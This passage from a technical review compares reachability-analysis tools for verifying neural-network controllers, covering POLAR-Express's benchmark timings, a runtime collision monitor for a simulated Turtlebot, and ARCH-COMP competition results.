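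Shen and Chou do not test POLAR-Express. The closest published figure is for POLAR, which took 231 seconds on a single processor core to verify its own quadrotor at radius 0.05 and order 2. That run covers 5 time units instead of 2 seconds and uses a different controller, but these differences probably don't account for a gap of more than a thousandfold, so most of it must come from the hardware and the simpler Taylor models.

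The loss of precision is noticeable on harder problems. For a planar robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range of the hand's position was 1.8 to 2.0 times as wide as the simulated range. Splitting the initial set into 512 parts reduced this to between 1.4 and 1.5 times. A graphics processor handles the parts in parallel, so the calculation time rose only from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

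The computed sets become looser over longer time horizons. In tests of a quadrotor with a neural-network controller, their median volume was 1.9 times the simulated volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times when the horizon was five times as long. These medians exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinitely large. With eight splits, the ratio at the longest horizon fell to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets fell to 24%.

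DiffReach can also compute how the size of the reachable set changes with the network's weights. Shen and Chou use this to train networks that are easier to verify, by adding a penalty for large reachable sets. They also ran a planner based on DiffReach on a real robot arm that pushes a T-shaped object, at about 10 plans per second. The guarantee applies to a learned model of the object's motion, so it doesn't cover errors in that model.

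### Checking a robot while it drives

POLAR-Express is fast enough to check small systems while they operate. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, used it to supervise a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, as it made a left turn between walls. The robot's state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. A ReLU network with two hidden layers sets its speed and turning rate. The network was trained on 100 demonstrations without obstacles, so it has not learned to avoid them.

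Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express computes the set of states the robot could reach over the next ten steps under the network's control. If this set overlaps an obstacle, a simple backup controller takes over and steers around it. Meanwhile, POLAR-Express continues to analyse the network, which resumes control once its reachable set no longer overlaps an obstacle.

With ten steps, the average calculation fitted into 0.2 seconds for Taylor models up to order 3. Raising the order of the Bernstein polynomials made little difference to the time, as expected for approximations in a single variable. Looking further ahead took longer, and 15 steps took 0.26 seconds, which is too long. It also made the robot more cautious, with the backup controller in charge for 29 seconds with a 30-step horizon, compared with 21 seconds for ten steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to accumulated over-approximation,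 which can trigger a switch to the backup controller when no collision is possible.

This setup doesn't guarantee the robot's safety. Yang and colleagues assume that the backup controller always avoids the obstacle, and they acknowledge that this controller could leave the robot in a state from which the network can't recover. Their time limit is on the average calculation time, but a safety monitor needs a limit on the longest. At its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, the robot moves 4.4 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, so a late result could matter near an obstacle. The robot also estimates its position from laser measurements using a statistical method that doesn't guarantee a bound on the error.

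### Controllers that work from images

The Turtlebot carries a laser scanner, but its network receives only the estimated position and heading. A controller that works directly from camera images is much harder to verify. The Taylor models would need a formula for the image that the camera records in each state, and such a formula rarely exists. Image networks can also have hundreds of layers. The Taylor models would not need a variable for every pixel, however, because their variables are the plant's starting coordinates.

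Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, avoid this problem by training one or more small networks to imitate the image controller and verifying those instead. The small networks take the plant's state as input rather than the image, and their training penalises large Lipschitz constants, which makes them easier to analyse. The December 2022 version of POLAR then computes their reachable sets.

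The small networks don't match the original exactly, so Geng and colleagues measure the difference. They run both controllers from random starting states and record the largest distance between the two trajectories in each run. With 99 runs and a required confidence of 95%, the bound is the 95th smallest of these distances. They enlarge POLAR's reachable sets by that amount. Another version measures the difference between the control inputs.

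The method was applied to a pendulum, the mountain car and a cart that balances a pole. Its guarantee is weaker than POLAR's, because POLAR's theorem covers every state in the initial set, while the enlarged sets cover a randomly drawn starting state with probability at least 95%, so some starting states may lead outside them.

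## Speed and tightness against other tools

The developers of POLAR and POLAR-Express have compared their tools with others twice, and both times their own tool settled every benchmark and was usually the fastest. The size of its advantage depends heavily on the competing tool, the benchmark and the settings. An annual competition offers some outside evidence, but POLAR has entered it only once, in 2022.

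### POLAR against ReachNN*, Sherlock and Verisig 2.0

*POLAR* compares run times on 28 controllers. Of these, 24 belong to Benchmarks 1 to 6, small systems with two to four state variables and four controllers each. The other four are for a car with adaptive cruise control, a quadrotor that follows a planner, the rotating rigid body (the "attitude control" benchmark), and the quadrotor with 12 state variables. A tool succeeds if it returns "Yes" or "No".

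The test machine had a six-core 2.2 GHz Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. POLAR, Sherlock and Verisig 2.0 each ran on a single core, while ReachNN* also used a small graphics card.

Few of the other tools support every controller. Sherlock accepts only ReLU networks, Verisig 2.0 accepts only sigmoid and tanh, and ReachNN* accepts only controllers with a single output. The table gives some of the times in seconds. A dash means the tool doesn't support the controller.

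| Controller | POLAR | ReachNN* | Sherlock | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 2, sigmoid | 10 | 12 | – | 11 |
| Benchmark 2, tanh | 3 | 75 | – | Unknown |
| Benchmark 5, ReLU | 5 | 117 | 15 | – |
| Benchmark 6, ReLU | 19 | 1,130 | 35 | – |
| Benchmark 6, sigmoid | 30 | 13,350 | – | 121 |
| Benchmark 6, tanh | 32 | 2,416 | – | 100 |
| Benchmark 6, ReLU and tanh | 20 | 1,413 | – | – |
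| Adaptive cruise control | 312 | Unknown | – | 5,045 |
| Quadrotor with planner | 61 | – | – | 1,065 |
| Attitude control | 194 | – | – | Unknown |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | 1,271 | – | – | Unknown |

*POLAR* summarises its results as "on average 8x and up to 71x faster" than the second-fastest tool. The factor of 71 comes from Benchmark 6 with ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output, where POLAR took 20 seconds and ReachNN* took 1,413. ReachNN* was the only other tool that could handle this mix of activations. It ran out of memory on the test machine, so the developers timed it on another machine with 128 GB of memory. The paper doesn't name that machine's processor.

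The 71-fold speed-up therefore comes from comparing POLAR with one slow tool on different hardware. On the other three controllers for Benchmark 6, which Sherlock or Verisig 2.0 could handle, POLAR was only 1.8 to 4.0 times as fast as the fastest competing tool.

The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the average. On 24 of the 28 controllers, at least one rival succeeded, and the mean speed-up for those 24 is 9.1. Leaving out cruise control and the quadrotor with a planner gives 8.4, which is closest to the published figure. A few large values raise the mean considerably. Without the factor of 71, it would be 6.4, and the median of all 24 is only 3.6. Some of the ratios are also imprecise because the times are rounded to whole seconds. On Benchmark 4 with ReLU, for example, 9 seconds against 1 could be a speed-up of anywhere from 6 to 19.

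The larger systems are better evidence for POLAR. It was 16 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 on cruise control and 17 times as fast on the quadrotor with a planner, with both tools running on one core of the same machine. On attitude control, Verisig 2.0 crashed after a few steps. NNV reached step 25 of 30 by splitting the set of states into many parts, then ran out of memory.

On the 12-variable quadrotor, Verisig 2.0 needed more than five hours for the first three steps, and at the fourth step the remainders of the controller's outputs reached 10¹⁵. POLAR completed all 50 steps in 21 minutes. The initial set was the largest in the ablation study, and POLAR could barely handle it. The paper doesn't test the other tools on smaller initial sets, so it's unclear how much larger a set POLAR can handle than they can.

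### POLAR-Express against six tools

Wang and colleagues ran the POLAR-Express experiments on a machine with the same processor specification, and they tested their own tool with both one and 12 threads. Their main table covers 29 controllers. It leaves out the quadrotor with a planner, which they report separately, and adds the mountain car and the docking spacecraft. The six other tools are Verisig 2.0, CORA, JuliaReach, RINO, NNV and α,β-CROWN combined with Flow*.

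Wang and colleagues tuned every tool's settings for each benchmark, aiming for reachable sets of similar size so that they could compare running times. When a tool couldn't settle a benchmark, they reported its result with the best settings they could find.

| Tool | Controllers tried | Yes or No | Unknown | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 28 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
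| JuliaReach | 28 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| RINO | 17 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 29 | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| NNV | 29 | 0 | 23 | 6 |

POLAR-Express was the only tool to reach a conclusive result for every controller. Its clearest advantage was on the 12-variable quadrotor, where it completed 50 control steps in 529 seconds with 12 threads. JuliaReach's reachable set exploded after 25 steps, CORA failed after 20, and none of the other tools got past the third step.

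Only three of the tools could handle the quadrotor with a planner, whose velocity changes abruptly. POLAR-Express verified this system in 13 seconds and Verisig 2.0 in 961 seconds. The combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* ran for three hours and returned "Unknown".

On nine of the 29 controllers, however, another tool reached the same verdict faster than POLAR-Express at either thread setting. The count rises to 13 when only the single-threaded version is compared. The table below lists the nine controllers from the first count, along with cruise control and the 12-variable quadrotor. Times are in seconds, and those for POLAR-Express are with 12 threads.

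| Controller | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach | RINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 2, sigmoid | 0.54 | 6.5 | 1.1 | Unknown | 0.3 |
| Benchmark 3, sigmoid | 4.1 | 38.2 | 2.6 | 17.5 | 2.8 |
| Benchmark 3, tanh | 4.0 | 31.9 | 2.4 | 17.7 | 6.5 |
| Benchmark 4, tanh | 0.25 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 16.9 | 0.1 |
| Benchmark 5, tanh | 4.2 | 74.2 | 1.2 | Unknown | 2.7 |
| Benchmark 5, ReLU and tanh | 2.5 | – | 1.7 | Unknown | – |
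| Benchmark 6, tanh | 0.55 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | 45.5 | Unknown | 33.5 | 37.3 | Did not finish |
| Attitude control | 8.6 | Unknown | 1.9 | 19.9 | 121 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 2.8 | 1,980 | 3.7 | Unknown | 10.1 |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | 529 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Did not finish |

POLAR-Express was faster than Verisig 2.0 on every controller for which both tools gave a definite result. It was 8 to 47 times faster on Benchmarks 1 to 6 and the mountain car, and 720 times faster on cruise control.

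CORA came much closer to POLAR-Express in speed. On the 25 controllers that both tools settled, POLAR-Express took a total of 86 seconds with 12 threads or 103 seconds with one, while CORA took 110 seconds. The spacecraft accounts for a large part of each total, but CORA was also more than four times as fast as POLAR-Express on attitude control.

POLAR-Express's relative speed depends heavily on the activation function. Its single-threaded version was faster than CORA on 11 of the 12 controllers with ReLU hidden layers, sometimes by a factor of more than 20, probably because the ReLU method does almost no computation for neurons that stay on one side of zero. Another tool was faster on eight of the 17 controllers with sigmoid or tanh hidden layers.

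The division into range and functional methods doesn't predict these results well. Verisig 2.0, a functional method, returned "Unknown" for both the spacecraft and attitude control, while CORA and JuliaReach, which Wang and colleagues class as range methods, verified both. The two weakest tools, NNV and the α,β-CROWN combination, are range methods, as the division would predict. Wang and colleagues attribute the combination's long run times to loose bounds, since α,β-CROWN itself is fast.

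### An unexplained speed-up

Wang and colleagues state that single-threaded POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR for networks without ReLU. If so, the two evaluations should give similar times for such networks, but many of the times in the later evaluation are far shorter.

| Controller | POLAR | POLAR-Express, one thread | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 2, tanh | 3 s | 3.2 s | 0.9 |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | 1,271 s | 1,007 s | 1.3 |
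| Benchmark 3, sigmoid | 37 s | 7.9 s | 4.7 |
| Benchmark 5, tanh | 31 s | 3.8 s | 8 |
| Attitude control | 194 s | 10.6 s | 18 |
| Benchmark 6, tanh | 32 s | 0.75 s | 43 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 312 s | 4.5 s | 69 |

Neither the first preprint by Wang and colleagues nor the later manuscript explains the change. Different hardware is unlikely to be the reason, since the processor specification is the same. More efficient code might explain part of it, but a general improvement would probably speed up most benchmarks by similar factors, and the actual factors range from 0.9 to 69.

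Different settings seem the most likely explanation. A lower polynomial order or fewer flowpipes per control step can save a lot of time, and the verdict stays the same as long as the reachable set remains small enough. On the quadrotor, POLAR needed order 4 to finish, so there was little room to save time this way, which is consistent with the small speed-up there.

The cruise-control models may also differ. *POLAR* lists six state variables, while the later manuscript describes its version as eight-dimensional. But extra variables would normally make the calculation slower.

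The change makes it hard to say how much faster POLAR's method is than Verisig 2.0's. On cruise control, it is 16 times faster in the first evaluation and about 440 times faster in the second, even though POLAR-Express ran on one thread and Verisig 2.0 on several. If new settings can make an unchanged algorithm 69 times faster, poor settings could slow another tool just as much.

### Tuning, timing and errors

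Wang and colleagues tuned the other tools for each benchmark, which is fairer than using default values, and published the settings for every tool so others can check them. But the comparison is fully fair only if they tuned all seven tools equally well, and developers know their own tool best. A result of "Unknown" means only that they found no settings that worked.

JuliaReach's developers reported stronger results. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2022) claimed state-of-the-art performance for their method and said their implementation was the first to successfully analyse every problem in an annual competition. Wang and colleagues' tests of JuliaReach ended in "Unknown" for all eight controllers of Benchmarks 2 and 5. Both reports can be accurate, because the benchmarks differ and each group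 chose the settings for its own tests.

Wang and colleagues probably put JuliaReach at a disadvantage in their timing comparison. By default, the tool runs each calculation twice and reports only the second run's time. Wang and colleagues reported the first run's time instead, reasoning that the second run may benefit from cached data or saved results. But JuliaReach is written in Julia, which compiles functions when a program first calls them, so the first run can include compilation time. POLAR-Express is written in C++ and compiled before it runs.

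JuliaReach's running times suggest a large fixed overhead. It took between 16.6 and 20.4 seconds on each of the 24 controllers in Benchmarks 1 to 6, although Benchmark 3 has six times as many control steps as Benchmark 2. Wang and colleagues also noticed this and found that memory allocation took up the largest part of the time.

If about 16 seconds of each run is a fixed cost, the analysis would take about 4 seconds for attitude control and 21 for the spacecraft, compared with 8.6 and 45.5 seconds for POLAR-Express. This estimate is rough because the fixed cost could vary between benchmarks. The first-run time is still the right measure for an engineer who verifies a single controller and then closes the program, but the time without the fixed cost is more relevant to someone who runs many analyses in one session.

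Wang and colleagues reported in their first preprint that CORA's reachable sets for the 12-variable quadrotor didn't contain all the simulated trajectories, so they weren't valid over-approximations. On Benchmark 5, both CORA's reachable sets and its simulations differed from those of the other tools. An enclosure that is too small can't make a simulation wrong, so in that case CORA may have been analysing a different system, perhaps because of an error in loading the model or the network.

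According to their later manuscript, Wang and colleagues fixed an internal bug in CORA after its developers replied and confirmed it, then updated the table. The quadrotor entry changed from a soundness error after 2,219 seconds to "Unknown" after 2,297 seconds and 20 control steps. CORA's other entries stayed the same, including the four for Benchmark 5. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the bug had affected them.

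The first preprint therefore does not justify dismissing CORA as unsound, but CORA's Benchmark 5 results remain doubtful. Even without them, at least one other tool was faster than POLAR-Express on eight controllers, because RINO was also faster on Benchmark 5 with tanh.

RINO's failures also come from software errors rather than loose bounds. Wang and colleagues attribute three of them to division by zero, although their table lists four runs that didn't finish. A corrected version might settle some of these cases. NNV may have had less memory than the other tools in the first evaluation, since *POLAR* lists 16 GB for the test machine but reports that NNV used up all 8 GB.

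### How strong the evidence on tightness is

According to both evaluations, the POLAR tools compute the tightest reachable sets, but the evidence consists of plots and verification verdicts, and neither evaluation reports the widths of the different tools' sets.

Wang and colleagues write that the plotted sets from POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 almost overlap on the lower-dimensional benchmarks. On the higher-dimensional ones, Verisig 2.0's sets are much larger or stop early. CORA's sets are about as tight as those of POLAR-Express on some benchmarks. The plots don't include JuliaReach or RINO, which have their own plotting functions, so the paper's only evidence of their tightness is whether they could settle each benchmark.

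According to the text of the earlier paper's appendix, POLAR's sets are the tightest in all the examples, but the caption of the plots lists one exception.

The second evaluation compares the running times of tools tuned to produce similar sets, so those sets can't also show which tool is tightest. They can show only where a tool failed to match the others. A clearer test would give each tool the same amount of time and report the width of its final set, or fix the width and report the time.

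### The annual competition

In the neural-network control category of ARCH-COMP, developers choose the settings for their own tools, which avoids the main weakness of the POLAR evaluations. The category's most recent results are from 2026.

| Year | Participating tools | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR | 10 |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | 10 |
| 2024 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
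| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | 12 |

ARCH-COMP has never timed POLAR or POLAR-Express on the same machine as rival tools. POLAR took part only in 2022, when developers measured times on their own machines, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues warn readers to take the different processors and programming languages into account. By 2026, the organisers ran every tool on the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Holzinger and Ladner, in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged the submissions of all four participating tools to be repeatable.

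POLAR-Express's published times are not directly comparable with the competition's, because the machines and most of the problems differ. Wang and colleagues write that only Benchmark 6, attitude control and the 12-variable quadrotor appear in the competition, with minor changes in some cases. The competition's cruise-control problem, for example, has six state variables instead of eight and a network with five layers instead of three.

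Benchmark 6, which the competition calls TORA, is the closest match. It is a mechanical oscillator with a rotating mass. For two TORA controllers, the competition uses the same initial set and target as Wang and colleagues. The task for a third controller is harder because the initial set is 0.1 wide in all four directions, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 in Benchmark 6, and the state must stay within a safe box for 20 seconds instead of reaching a target within 5 seconds.

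Results from the competition are also hard to compare. One benchmark models a system that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. Every second, one of nine ReLU networks selects an instruction, and the pilot may respond with any of up to three accelerations. Ten steps therefore allow up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, acceleration sequences.

In 2022, the organisers let tools that couldn't track all these choices assume a single acceleration at each step, either the worst one or the middle one, so two tools could both report success after proving different statements. In the 2026 results, immrax's times are also for a different problem from the one POLAR-Express solves. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax treats the network as if it updated the control input continuously, while the benchmarks keep the input constant between calls.

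Sasaki and colleagues state that the competition aims to present the range of existing tools, not to rank them, and that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools. The developers of the participating tools also helped write the reports. The competition still helps show how the field has changed since the POLAR evaluations.

### Newer tools and newer versions

CROWN-Reach, which first took part in 2024, is the newcomer most relevant to POLAR-Express. Like Wang and colleagues' baseline, it is built on α,β-CROWN and Flow*. The baseline passes only a range of control inputs to the plant, whereas CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output between linear functions of the state and combines these bounds symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models, so the control input and the state can partly cancel. It would count as a functional method under Wang and colleagues' classification. The baseline's poor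 results are therefore weak evidence of how CROWN-Reach would perform.

The tool also splits the initial set into smaller parts and analyses them in parallel on GPUs and CPUs. Linear bounds capture less of a network's curvature than POLAR-Express's higher-order polynomials do, but the network is nearly linear over a small enough part. The number of parts can grow quickly with the number of uncertain state variables, which is likely to be the method's weakness.

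CROWN-Reach also accepts more kinds of network. Sasaki and colleagues say it handles residual blocks, in which a signal can skip layers, and custom operations, and that its bound calculation can scale to very large networks. The POLAR papers cover only feed-forward networks with a few layers. At the time of the 2026 report, CROWN-Reach's developers were still preparing a paper on the algorithm, and the tool has not competed against POLAR-Express at ARCH-COMP.

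The older tools have also improved. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes speed-ups of up to tenfold, for example for JuliaReach on the oscillator's ReLU controller and for NNV on the oscillator's two controllers with mixed activations. In Wang and colleagues' earlier tests, NNV returned "Unknown" for all four of the oscillator's controllers. Its developers may have since improved the tool or found better settings.

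In 2026, JuliaReach's developers reorganised its Taylor-model libraries, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the older code. Sasaki and colleagues report that this notably sped up some benchmarks. CORA can now refine its approximation of individual neurons automatically. For most competition benchmarks, it runs without manual intervention, first simulating random trajectories to look for a violation and then, if it finds none, trying to prove the property.

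Wang and colleagues' table thus compares the tools as they were in about 2023. The large gap between POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 may well remain, since Verisig 2.0 did not take part in any of the five competitions from 2022 to 2026. The comparison with CORA and JuliaReach is less certain, because CORA was already close to POLAR-Express in total time and both tools have changed considerably. A current ranking would require running POLAR-Express, CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach on one machine, with each tool's developers choosing its settings.
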